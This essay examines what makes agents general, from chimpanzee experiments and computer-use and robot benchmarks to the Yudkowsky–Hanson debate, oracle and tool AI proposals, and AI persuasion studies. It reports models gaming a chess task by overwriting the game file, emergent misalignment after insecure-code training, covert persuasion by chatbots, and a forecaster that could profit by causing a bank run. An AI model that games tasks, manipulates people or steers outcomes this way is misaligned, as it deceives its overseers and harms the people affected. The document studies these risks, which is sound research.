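People's reasoning doesn't always appear general. The psychologist Peter Wason showed people four cards, marked D, F, 3 and 7, and asked which they would turn over to test the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The correct choice is the D and the 7, but 90 to 95% of people choose otherwise, even if they have studied logic. Cosmides and Tooby found that people do much better when the rule is that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement, although the physical action is the same. Cosmides explained these results by a module for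 detecting cheats. Hurley concluded that people have a general ability that they sometimes fail to use, and that their use of language is evidence of this ability.

### Chimpanzees, candy and numerals

One of Hurley's main examples was Sheba, a chimpanzee studied by the psychologist Sarah Boysen. Sheba could point to either of two dishes of candy. Another chimpanzee got the candy in the dish she pointed to, and Sheba got the candy in the other, so she would do best by pointing to the smaller amount. But she kept pointing to the larger amount far more often than she would have by chance.

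Boysen had already taught Sheba the numerals 1 to 4. When Boysen put numerals in the dishes instead of candy, Sheba immediately began choosing the smaller number. When Boysen used candy again, Sheba went back to choosing the larger amount. Sheba could make the same gesture throughout, and the rule for getting more candy had not changed. Hurley suggested that the symbols let Sheba use a reason that she couldn't use when looking at the candy.

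The rival explanation is that Sheba understood the rule but could not stop herself from reaching towards the bigger pile. Very young children have a similar difficulty. In an experiment by James Russell and colleagues, a child could get a chocolate only by pointing to an empty box, and children under three kept pointing to the box with the chocolate in it. Another team failed to replicate this result. In a later experiment, three-year-olds did better when they could use a pointer on a dial instead of a finger, though not from the first trial. The pointer might have made the reason available to them or helped them to hold back, and Hurley thought the evidence could not show which.

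Hurley had somewhat better evidence for the chimpanzees. Boysen and colleagues tested five of them on pairs of dishes, one holding candy and the other a numeral. If the difficulty were restraint, candy next to a numeral should have been especially tempting, but three of the chimpanzees did as well as they had with two numerals. Of the other two, one favoured candy whatever the amount and the other favoured numerals. Replacing the candy with rocks, which are not tempting, did not help much. However, Hurley noted that later work with mixed pairs gave different results, and she claimed only that the experiments illustrate a possibility. On either explanation, Sheba's problem was not that she lacked a type of action.

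Hurley also discussed experiments on what chimpanzees know about the minds of others. In one, a helper saw food go into one of two boxes and left, and then someone switched the boxes. Chimpanzees still trusted the helper's outdated advice. In another, a subordinate chimpanzee competed for food with a dominant one, and went for the food more often when the dominant one had not seen where it was. Perhaps chimpanzees can take account of what others have seen when they compete over food, but not when they cooperate. Or the subordinates may simply have learned that trying was pointless when a rival had been facing the food, which would require no insight into minds.

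### A dispute about the vocabulary

In *Charting control-space*, a reply to the 2003 paper, the philosopher Kim Sterelny agreed with Hurley that there is a wide range between a creature of habit and a full reasoner, and that it is worth mapping. But he doubted that "intentional agent" and other everyday psychological terms are the right ones for mapping it. People use these terms mainly to make sense of one another, coordinate their plans and assign responsibility, and Sterelny argued that these purposes do not arise in our dealings with animals. If the terms are also a poor guide to how human brains control behaviour, they are unlikely to suit other creatures better.

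Hurley answered that many people have coordinated their behaviour more with animals than with human beings from distant cultures, and have found it natural to interpret the animals they work with. She also held that people need no practical reason to be interested in making sense of animals. Her claims were about what an animal can do, and she did not expect everyday terms to correspond to parts of the brain.

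Whether an agent has reasons in the full sense matters little for comparing its generality with that of other agents. An experimenter can make an action useless and see whether the agent stops doing it, or present the same problem in another context and see whether the solution carries over. Neither test requires settling that question, so both can be applied to machines. Below, "reasons" means any information about goals, means and circumstances that changes what a system does in an appropriate way.

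### One output format for many actions

In 2022, Scott Reed and colleagues at DeepMind trained one neural network, Gato, to produce an unusually varied set of outputs. Its 604 tasks included captioning images, chatting, playing Atari games and stacking blocks with a robot arm. The researchers turned all the data into tokens, or numbered units. They assigned a number to each word fragment and each possible button press, and converted continuous quantities, such as commands to a robot's joint, into one of 1,024 levels. Gato only predicted the next number in a sequence, and other software turned its predictions into words, button presses or movements.

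How many types of action Gato had depends on whether we count its outputs, which were all predicted numbers, or the many things those numbers did. Using the same format for every task let one network perform many kinds of task. It did not ensure that what Gato learned in one task would help it in another, because Gato learned mostly by imitating recordings of each kind of task. It could therefore have learned to play Atari games separately from learning to stack blocks.

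Most of the later growth in reach has come from connecting models to ordinary computers. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent of 2025 as operating directly on the screen. OSWorld, an influential test of such agents, consists of 369 tasks on real operating systems. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), an agent in OSWorld receives screenshots and can move the mouse, click, scroll, use the keyboard and manage windows. These few basic actions are enough to operate almost any program a person can. Reported scores for several models have since exceeded the human level on a revised version of the test (*cua-speedrun*, 2026).

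Those tasks were short, taking a person a median of about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 longer ones, with a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must claim travel expenses. It reads a guide to the company's rules, finds receipts in an email account, matches them with bank charges and gets the employee's details from an old report. A new email may arrive halfway through and change what the agent should claim.

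The best model in the June 2026 paper, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the available credit when partial success counted. Clicks, terminal commands, keyboard shortcuts and waiting made up 80% of the agents' actions. The researchers found that agents usually failed because they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, or did not check their work, rather than because they could not operate a program. An agent that keeps following a plan after an email has made the plan useless is a little like the animal that keeps approaching the food place. More types of action would not have helped with most of these failures.

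But the agents could often use one means in place of another. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to software, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between these and the visible interface. At least one task could be solved either way.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has since reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 for the model released in September 2026, at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) specifies that these figures come from simulations on the offline part of the benchmark, so the difference between 20.6% and 72.6% does not measure progress since June. The comparison between OpenAI's two models suggests that a system can become considerably more capable with the same mouse and keyboard. It is weaker evidence of transfer to a new type of action,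 because developers have prioritized computer use and models have had the chance to learn it directly.

### Language models in robot bodies

Robots are a harder test, because moving a hand is less like writing text than pressing a key is. In the first systems, the language model left the movement to something else. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes one such system, Google's SayCan (2022). In SayCan, a language model divided a task such as cleaning up a spill into steps such as finding a rag, but it could not direct the robot's movements itself.

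Language models can do badly at physical tasks even when the movements are easy. In a 2025 experiment, described by Jacobs in *LLMs tried to run a robot in the real world*, researchers at Andon Labs let language models control a robot vacuum cleaner with a few broad actions, including driving to a location, rotating and taking pictures. The job was to help deliver butter in an office. The best model completed 40% of the tasks. People with the same robot and the same actions completed 95%, so the difference must have come from how they chose among the actions.

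Newer models can specify movements directly. GPT-6 Astra sets the positions of a robot's gripper, and it briefly led RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks, ahead of models built for robots. But Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that the average scores hid opposite strengths. Astra excelled at tasks that required knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with tasks that required precision. The best specialised models were more precise but couldn't cope with changes in what the task meant. Which model leads such a ranking therefore depends partly on how many tasks of each kind the designers included.

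On 25 November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis published a trial of nine language models on a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes the robot as having 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models wrote code to direct it, and a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs on each of ten household and industrial tasks and could save instructions for itself. It then attempted the same tasks with different layouts and lighting.

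The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine models earned full marks for walking around packages in a warehouse, and Astra also did very well at playing a toy piano and using an abacus. But no model got any laundry into a washing machine, and the models placed a total of five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. The main difficulty was grasping. Whenever a model moved a box onto a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers.

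This is good evidence that the ability to write and revise programs can extend to controlling a body, at least when the models can practise and something else handles balance. The boxes are a modest example of finding another way to reach the same goal. The dishes show that the ability does not extend to every kind of movement. It is sometimes hard to tell why the models failed. In a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of them still broke it at least once. They might have ignored the warning when they wrote their code, or they might have considered it but been unable to make the hand move gently enough.

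Another test, Robots' Last Exam, comes closer to isolating the effect of the body. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports the results from 28 November 2026. Nine models attempted 16 complete jobs in simulated cafés, shops, laboratories and other workplaces. When they controlled free-floating grippers, Claude Fable 5.2 finished five jobs and GPT-6.2 Astra finished one. When they controlled a simulated robot with two arms and ordinary joints, none of the nine finished any, although they knew just as much about how to do the jobs.

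This is partly because instructions for a movement depend on the body that makes it. Fung (2026), in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box*, gives the example of folding a shirt. One robot can transfer to another what a shirt looks like, what counts as a good fold, or how to tell when a sleeve is trapped. The second robot still has to learn to fold with its own hands and joints and, if it stands on two legs, to keep its balance when it reaches across the table. Knowledge of the goal transfers more easily than knowledge of how to move. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found the same pattern in July 2026. Language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller.

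Training can also be broad within robotics. Exame's *IA para robôs chineses acerta pouco mais da metade das tarefas inéditas* (2026) reports that a model from the Chinese company X Square Robot completed 55.1% of 312 tasks on physical robots without demonstrations or adjustments for each task. The model had already been trained on robot data, so these were new tasks within a type of action it had already learned.

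Changing the actions available to a model can make a large difference to its performance, even if the model stays the same. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which the group Robocurve asked Astra to stand three bottles upright using real robot arms. With the original controls, it succeeded in five of ten attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. The researchers then let it adjust the speed of its movements and send several commands in one response. It succeeded in all ten attempts, in a median of four minutes, and the average computing cost fell from $164.34 to $12.72. The arms could already make the necessary movements, but the new controls let Astra combine them quickly enough to finish within its allowed number of model calls.

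## Choosing means from any domain

In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by choosing good moves. Telephoning him in the middle of the night, so that he came to the board tired, might also have improved its chances. The AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this example in *General intelligence* to explain what AlphaGo lacked. The program aimed for a winning position, but it could plan only with legal Go moves and could not learn about anything else.

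Yudkowsky describes general intelligence as the ability to learn to model many different domains and to make plans that operate within and across them. An agent that can plan across domains can choose whatever means serve its goal, even means from a different domain than the goal. Alignment researchers usually mean something like this when they call a system general.

### What the phone call requires

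Abstract Go consists only of positions and rules, so legal moves are the only way to win and AlphaGo had no other options to consider. But an actual game takes place in the world, and Yudkowsky lists some of the other things that affect the final position: the computers running the program, the people who wrote it, the opponent's professional pride, the prize money, the car that brought him to the match, and everything that might have disturbed his sleep. An agent could try to win by influencing any of these.

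To think of the phone call, an agent would have to learn that it has an opponent, that the opponent is human, that people play worse after a bad night, that a ringing phone wakes them, and that some internet services can place calls. An agent that understood telephones perfectly but knew nothing about people would have no reason to call. The agent has to understand every domain its plan involves. A recent theorem about goal-reaching agents makes this requirement precise for a restricted setting.

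The benefit of knowing more domains therefore grows faster than their number. Suppose a plan draws on three of 20 domains. There are 1,140 possible combinations, but an agent that understands only ten of the domains can use 120 of them, about a tenth. Twenty specialists who never shared information could not use any of the combinations. The chemical plant with separate finance and chemistry services had this problem when the price of its solvent doubled.

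Connecting AlphaGo to a telephone would not have helped. It would have had a new type of action, but nothing it knew would have linked dialling to winning. Now imagine a general agent whose only possible output is the position of its next stone. It cannot call anyone, but it can still use what it knows about people, perhaps by making the game complicated when its opponent is short of time. This agent has exactly the same actions as AlphaGo and many more reasons for choosing between them. On Yudkowsky's account, generality is a matter of the range of decisions an agent can make, while its types of action limit which of its plans it can carry out. (Much of this agent's knowledge would go unused, so an observer might easily mistake it for an ordinary Go program.)

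A general agent can also think of a plan and reject it. Most Go players could telephone their opponents at night but don't, because it would be cheating. If a system makes only legal moves, we can't tell from a record of its games whether it is narrow or just playing fairly.

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told language models to win against a powerful chess engine and let them type commands on the computer that ran the game. Some models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, tried to win by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the file that recorded where the pieces stood. An ordinary chess program could not find this plan, because it searches only through chess moves. The plan is much simpler than the phone call, since the models were already using typed commands to play and the file was easy to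 reach. But it is still cross-domain planning, because the goal came from chess and the means came from computing.

In an earlier blog post, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky defined intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used. Optimisation power is how strongly a system steers towards outcomes it prefers. If only one possible outcome in 1,024 is as good as the one a system achieves, its optimisation power is ten bits. Dividing by resources accounts for efficiency but not breadth. A chess program that runs well on a cheap phone is efficient but still narrow, so "cross-domain" has to remain a separate requirement.

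### The argument from chimpanzees

Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a person can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside it. Yudkowsky's main reason for believing in general intelligence is this difference between people and other animals, especially chimpanzees. His argument has four steps:

1. People learn far more domains than chimpanzees do, and natural selection cannot have prepared them specifically for most of these domains.
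2. People must therefore have abilities that help them in many unfamiliar domains at once.
3. Such abilities can exist only if the domains share cognitive subproblems, which are pieces of mental work that recur from one domain to another.
4. A system that is competent in one of these domains is therefore likely to be close to competence in many others.

The first step is hard to dispute, because the only species that can land probes on Mars can also prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and neither ability helped its ancestors reproduce. Yudkowsky distinguishes this breadth of ability from the general factor in people's test scores, which concerns differences within a species. He argues by analogy that an inventor working on the first aeroplane should ask how birds stay up at all, rather than why some pigeons fly better than others.

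Shared subproblems can be hard to see. An ancient Greek would have seen little in common between sailing a ship and working at a forge. Someone who knows a little neuroscience might notice that both require people to correct their movements in real time and to assemble small steps into larger ones. Because learning more about the brain has revealed more overlap between domains, Yudkowsky infers that we tend to underestimate it and should expect that there is more than we can currently see.

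AI research has also produced surprises in the other direction. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a written exchange with Yudkowsky from 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo observes that much less general systems than people had expected were enough for chess, Go, StarCraft and protein folding. People had overestimated how much these tasks shared with the rest of intelligent behaviour, so it is doubtful that learning more will always reveal more overlap.

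The fourth step is the weakest, partly because "close" could mean several things. It might mean that a skilled sailor could learn smithing quickly, or that a small change to a system's design would make it competent at the other task. It cannot mean already being able to do the other task, since a skilled sailor may be hopeless at a forge. The comparison with chimpanzees mainly supports the claim about learning. It is weaker evidence for the claim about design, because people and chimpanzees are only two of a very large number of possible kinds of mind.

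Direct comparisons of the two species give mixed results. Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested two-and-a-half-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans on a range of physical and social problems. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that the children did about as well as the chimpanzees on the physical problems and better than both apes on the social ones. Herrmann's team argued that this did not support the hypothesis that people differ from apes in general intelligence. But Yudkowsky's argument is about what people can eventually learn, such as how to land probes on Mars, and tests of toddlers don't measure that.

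The tests may also miss important differences. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons had results largely comparable to those of the apes on the same tests. *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours* cites other experiments in which children were better than chimpanzees at giving up a learned solution for a more efficient one. That flexibility would be useful in almost any domain.

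### Blue cars, red cars and Go

How close one competence is to another matters for AI safety. One could try to make AI safe by building a system that knows how to do good things but not bad things. Yudkowsky compares this to asking for a system that can drive blue cars but not red ones. A system that can drive any blue car can already handle unfamiliar roads, weather and traffic, which are the same for red cars. Its designers would have to add something specifically to stop it from driving red cars, and if that addition failed, the system would drive them well.

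Yudkowsky also rejects the opposite extreme, the view that even noughts and crosses would require all of human intelligence. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's similar examples of superhuman performance in narrow domains, including bats interpreting sonar and calculators doing arithmetic.

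Most real disputes fall between these cases. For example, an AI system might be a superhuman engineer while knowing little about human psychology. It helps to consider how much of the world a task involves. Go has fixed rules, and a program can practise against itself millions of times without learning anything about people. An engineer who designs a bridge can ignore psychology for much of the work, but not when predicting how crowds will walk across it.

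*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* questions the assumption that building a general intelligence and letting it specialise is one of the best ways to achieve a goal in a single domain. If specialised methods are usually cheaper, developers could produce many excellent narrow systems without coming close to a general one. But developers may prefer to train one general system and use it everywhere if specialised methods are expensive to invent.

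### General and human-level

Bostrom wrote of machines with "enough general intelligence to substitute for humans across the board". Yudkowsky argues that a machine could have general intelligence without being able to replace humans in this way. People have specialised abilities for walking, throwing stones and outwitting other people, as well as whatever makes them general. A machine that lacked these specialised abilities might be weaker than a person overall but still able to learn a wide variety of domains. Its intelligence would then be general but below the human level, and it might resemble neither an impaired person nor an animal.

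Conversely, a collection of programs might match people on every task in a long list but be unable to learn anything that was not on it. People are also not the upper limit of generality. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI able to rewrite its own code could give itself specialised algorithms for programming, whereas human programmers must use brains that evolved for other purposes.

A more general agent can still fail at a task that a narrower one can do. Suppose someone picks a long random string and publishes its hash, a scrambled summary that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. A tiny program that stores the string can output it, but a vastly more intelligent agent can't, unless it gets the string from that program or its owner. Yudkowsky warns against concluding from such cases that the range of domains people can learn is unremarkable. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Tool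 use and intelligence* notes that an AI might master enough domains to transform society even if it lacked social intuition.

### Many tools and a shared culture

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, rejects the idea of a powerful general core. He debated the future of AI with Yudkowsky in late 2008 and restated his position in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He argued that in industry and education, most of the value of tools comes from many specific ones, and relatively little from the most general. He expects minds to be similar, with a brain being smart because it has many powerful modules, none of them fully general, and uses many of them for each task. He has pointed out that even a general factor in test scores could arise this way. *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (Tooby, 2023) likewise describes the human mind as full of powerful, evolved tricks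 and heuristics.

Hanson attributes the difference between people and chimpanzees to culture. On the account he accepts, a person who has learned nothing from others is not much more capable than a chimpanzee. Our ancestors became somewhat better at watching one another, mapping what they saw onto their own bodies, controlling their hands and making distinct sounds. At some point these improvements let them accumulate discoveries across generations. Stout and Hecht (2017) describe this as one of two main kinds of explanation for human culture. The other is that individuals first became more intelligent and so could invent and master more.

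Small improvements in copying can have large effects. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes from person to person nine times on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95%, it passes on 19 times. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* uses this kind of result to suggest one reason why other species lack advanced cultural skills: culture may be of little use to them until they can copy accurately.

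The anthropologist Joseph Henrich collected evidence for the importance of culture. According to *Book Review*, a Slate Star Codex post about his book *The Secret of Our Success*, European explorers stranded in unfamiliar places usually starved, even with plenty of food around them. They had ordinary human brains but lacked local knowledge.

These cases show that raw intelligence is often not enough, but culture is not enough either, since a chimpanzee gains nothing from a library. The cultural explanation still needs a learner who can cope with very different subjects, as a person does when learning cooking, navigation and law from other people. It does undermine the assumption that this learner could have worked everything out alone. The shared ability that lets people act in so many domains may be largely an ability to learn from others.

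Hanson said he would change his mind if someone showed that a better architecture could make a system ten or a hundred times better, rather than 10% better. In 2019 he also thought human-level AI was at least a century away, which now looks much too long. Willison (2026) quotes a writer who observes that landmark systems from the Perceptron to AlphaFold were each trained for a particular purpose, whereas training language models produced something general. The success of one training recipe across so many domains counts against Hanson's view of tools. But the recipe uses an enormous quantity of human writing, so its success also supports his view of culture.

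### Present or absent, or a matter of degree

Thane Ruthenis argues in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. One of Ruthenis's analogies is Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation a Turing machine can. A system that falls just short of it is much more limited than one that has it. Ruthenis says people can likewise model any mathematical object, with pen and paper if necessary, and so can in principle understand any environment that mathematics can describe. They need this ability because the world is too large to represent in full. They have to use simplified descriptions, and a ball, a market or a story follows different rules from its parts.

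However, a laptop with nothing installed is also universal in this sense. An agent that can represent every environment may still fail to find a useful description of an unfamiliar one before it is too late to act, and agents can be better or worse at this. Ruthenis allows for such differences. *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?*, a reply to a reader's question, says that nearly everyone has it, but that the brain's limited computing power and its instincts restrict what it can do. A newly general AI might also be weak at first, much as people lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years before they built cities.

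This makes the view difficult to test. Ruthenis gives the example of a language model that reads "vulpnftj = -1" and works out "3 + vulpnftj". The model has almost certainly never seen this variable, but Ruthenis thinks it just puts the new name into a ready-made slot for variables. On this account, language models have a vast hierarchy of such structures and cannot create new ones after training. Ruthenis admits that a weak general intelligence would be very hard to distinguish from such a system by its behaviour. Whatever problem a model solves, a sceptic can suppose that it already had a suitable structure.

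Ngo holds that memorising patterns and general intelligence lie on a continuous spectrum. A system that has to memorise more and more patterns does better if it represents them abstractly and infers some parts from others. When the patterns come from the real world, this gradually produces a model of the world. Ngo acknowledged that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared. Yudkowsky replied that one could accept the spectrum and still doubt that systems built like GPT would reach human depth.

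Ngo also doubts that basic human cognitive algorithms changed much after the human and chimpanzee lineages split, since the brains are so similar and there was little time. He suggests that chimpanzees have considerable general intelligence, but that evolution did not direct it towards skills such as technology because chimpanzees had no accumulating culture to make those skills worthwhile. AI systems learn from human culture from the start, so he does not expect them to make the sudden jump that humans did.

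The view that generality comes in degrees fits current systems better, because they can extend what they know to some new problems but not others. On this view, generality could still improve suddenly.

### Transfer in language models

*AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) distinguishes two ways a system can become broad. Developers can train it on each task, much as engineers had to find a separate way to apply electricity to each job. Or it can learn from some tasks and then perform new ones with little or no further training, as people often do. Many systems combine the two. Both approaches may produce the same results on familiar tasks, so to tell them apart, researchers have to train a model in one domain and test it in another.

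Huan and colleagues tested whether gains in mathematics carry over to other domains in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They examined more than 20 models that had received further training to reason, and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not carried their gains over. They then trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone, using different methods. With reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems correctly, its improvement extended well to other domains. When the model learned to imitate worked solutions, it often lost some of its general abilities. The distance between two domains therefore depends on how a system learns as well as on what the domains have in common.

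Transfer also depends on what the system already knows. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng and colleagues trained models on problems from six domains. The models readily improved at mathematics, coding and science after training on other domains, but needed direct training to improve much at logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables. The first three domains are more common in the text that models initially learn from. Some apparent transfer may therefore come from using old knowledge better, which is less impressive than mastering an unfamiliar domain.

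The effects of training can also spread in unwanted ways. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. When asked a set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, and sometimes suggested that AI should enslave people. The training spread a disposition rather than a competence, but the result supports Yudkowsky's warning that developers may find it hard to confine what a system learns to one domain.

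Outstanding success in a single domain is weaker evidence of generality. In 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed what an AI might do before it became fully general. Ngo expected superhuman theorem-proving, programming and many kinds of scientific research. Yudkowsky could accept an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but considered designing advanced nanomachinery a different order of problem. Since both allowed for great feats in mathematics, such a feat would not settle how far mathematics is from engineering.

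The language models that wrote code to control a simulated humanoid had to work in a very different domain, although they could practise first. But performing well in a second domain is not the same as combining two domains in one plan. The travel-expenses task in OSWorld 2.0 comes closer to testing the ability to combine domains, because a single correct expense claim depends on facts from several places.

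## Systems that know many domains but only answer questions

Imagine a system that understands medicine, finance, engineering and psychology as well as the leading experts in each, but can only answer questions. It cannot send an email, buy a share or move a box. One could argue that this makes it narrow:

1. Answering questions is the system's only type of action.
2. A system with only one type of action can affect only a narrow range of things.
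3. A system can make decisions only about things it can affect.
4. The system therefore makes only a narrow range of decisions, so it is narrow.

The first premise depends on how we count actions, since each different answer could count as its own type of action, but we can grant it here. The third is hard to dispute. The second is false, as the evidence below shows, but the conclusion could still be true for another reason, depending on how the system selects its answers. Three well-known proposals differ on this point.

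### Oracles, tools and Scientist AI

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the word "oracle" for a system that only answers questions. This definition restricts what the system can produce but not how it chooses its answers. An oracle might report whatever it judges most likely to be true, or it might give the answers that promote some goal. Even a harmless-sounding goal, such as answering as many questions correctly as possible, could have odd results. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists some of Bostrom's concerns, including that an oracle might manipulate people into asking it easy questions, or simplify the world to make it easier to predict.

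Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. His example, in the passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice.

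*Tools versus agents* sets out Karnofsky's definitions of a tool and an agent. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The agent then performs that action, whereas the tool summarises the calculation for its user, including the likely consequences and the alternatives. If someone asked a tool how to prevent human suffering, it might list two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases, and the user could reject the first. The tool ranks the user's possible actions by a standard the user supplies, but it does not choose its summary to maximise anything.

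*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the most restricted proposal, a "Scientist AI" that combines a world model with an inference machine. The world model generates theories that could explain the available data, giving more weight to theories that are short and fit the data well. The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is correct by taking a weighted average over the theories. Suppose one theory has a weight of 70% and gives a drug a 10% chance of causing harm, while its rival has a weight of 30% and gives an 80% chance. The system would report 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 80% = 31%, whereas a system that used only the more likely theory would report 10%.

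In principle, each question has exactly one correct probability under the world model, so Scientist AI has no choice to make about its answer, though a neural network would only approximate that probability. The 2025 paper is a research plan, and similar methods had worked only on small theories in particular domains.

Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program that learns to sort pictures by matching its data as closely as possible is not goal-directed, but it would have a preference if its designers gave one category twice as much weight as another.

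### What an answer can change

Bengio and colleagues use "affordances" for the range of actions open to a system, and their example of someone with none is a person with locked-in syndrome, which causes almost total paralysis. Many people with the syndrome can still move their eyes, however. In the 1990s, the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking when an assistant, reading out the alphabet, reached the letter he wanted. A blink does almost nothing by itself, but Bauby could produce a book this way because someone wrote the letters down.

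A system that only answers questions can affect anything its readers can affect, so limiting its outputs need not limit outcomes. If a surgeon asks where to cut and follows the advice, the answer affects the patient. Google Maps only gives directions, but Gwern points out that so many drivers follow them that it can change traffic across a whole area, sometimes for the worse. The main constraints are that somebody has to ask, believe the answer and be able to act on it in time, so such a system cannot warn a sleeping family about a fire.

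Text can also change what people believe and what they are willing to do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group. The AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

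The AI systems' main advantage seems to have been how much they could write. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation also predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, so an inaccurate answer can still be influential.

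The last experiment measured behaviour. After talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. In the earlier experiments, the AI systems' effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

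A system that only answers also has little control over what people discuss with it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21.

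The larger figure is better evidence of what text can do when it has a reader's attention, and the smaller one is better evidence of what it does in ordinary use. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly finds no evidence that the persuasive power measured in studies has carried over to the real world. But persuasion is only one kind of influence, and people often act on answers because they are useful. Surgery, traffic, political opinions and charitable giving are already a wide range of things for one type of action to affect.

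### Knowledge, influence and decisions

The chatbots in those experiments had instructions to persuade, but an AI can also influence people without trying to. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with an AI. On a scale from 0 to 100, average belief fell by 10.9 points when the AI was told to persuade and by 11.6 points when it was told to inform. When the AI had to persuade without using evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The experiment could detect only large differences between conditions, and the informing AI still had to supply counterarguments. Even so, most of the effect seems to have come from the facts the AI presented, whether or not it was trying to persuade.

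We can therefore separate three things:

- A system has general knowledge if it can answer correctly in many domains.
- It has general influence if its outputs can change many kinds of things.
- It makes general decisions if, in many domains, it selects its outputs because of what they will bring about.

An encyclopaedia has general influence because its readers include doctors, engineers and voters, but it makes no decisions. Bauby had only one movement to communicate with, but he could still decide about anything he could express, for example by asking for a visitor or instructing a lawyer.

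The type of action a system takes may not show whether it makes decisions. Gwern mentions that YouTube used to predict which video a viewer would watch next, then switched to reinforcement learning. Both versions only recommend videos, but the second selects them for their consequences, such as more viewing.

A system that selects its answers only for accuracy makes no decisions about outcomes, whatever it knows, unless its answers affect those outcomes and its measure of accuracy favors some of them over others. Suppose a system publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If it announces 5%, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 5% chance of failing. If it announces 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance becomes 99%. Either forecast would be correct once published, but the expected squared error is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and only 0.99 ×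 0.01 = 0.0099 for the 99% forecast. If the developers reward the system for keeping its average squared error low, it would do best by announcing 99% and causing a bank run.

Bengio and colleagues would solve this by having the system predict as if it did not exist or could not affect the world. It then has nothing to gain from alarming the depositors. But its forecasts may be wrong in a world where people read them. For instance, a forecast that a road will be clear could lead drivers to fill it.

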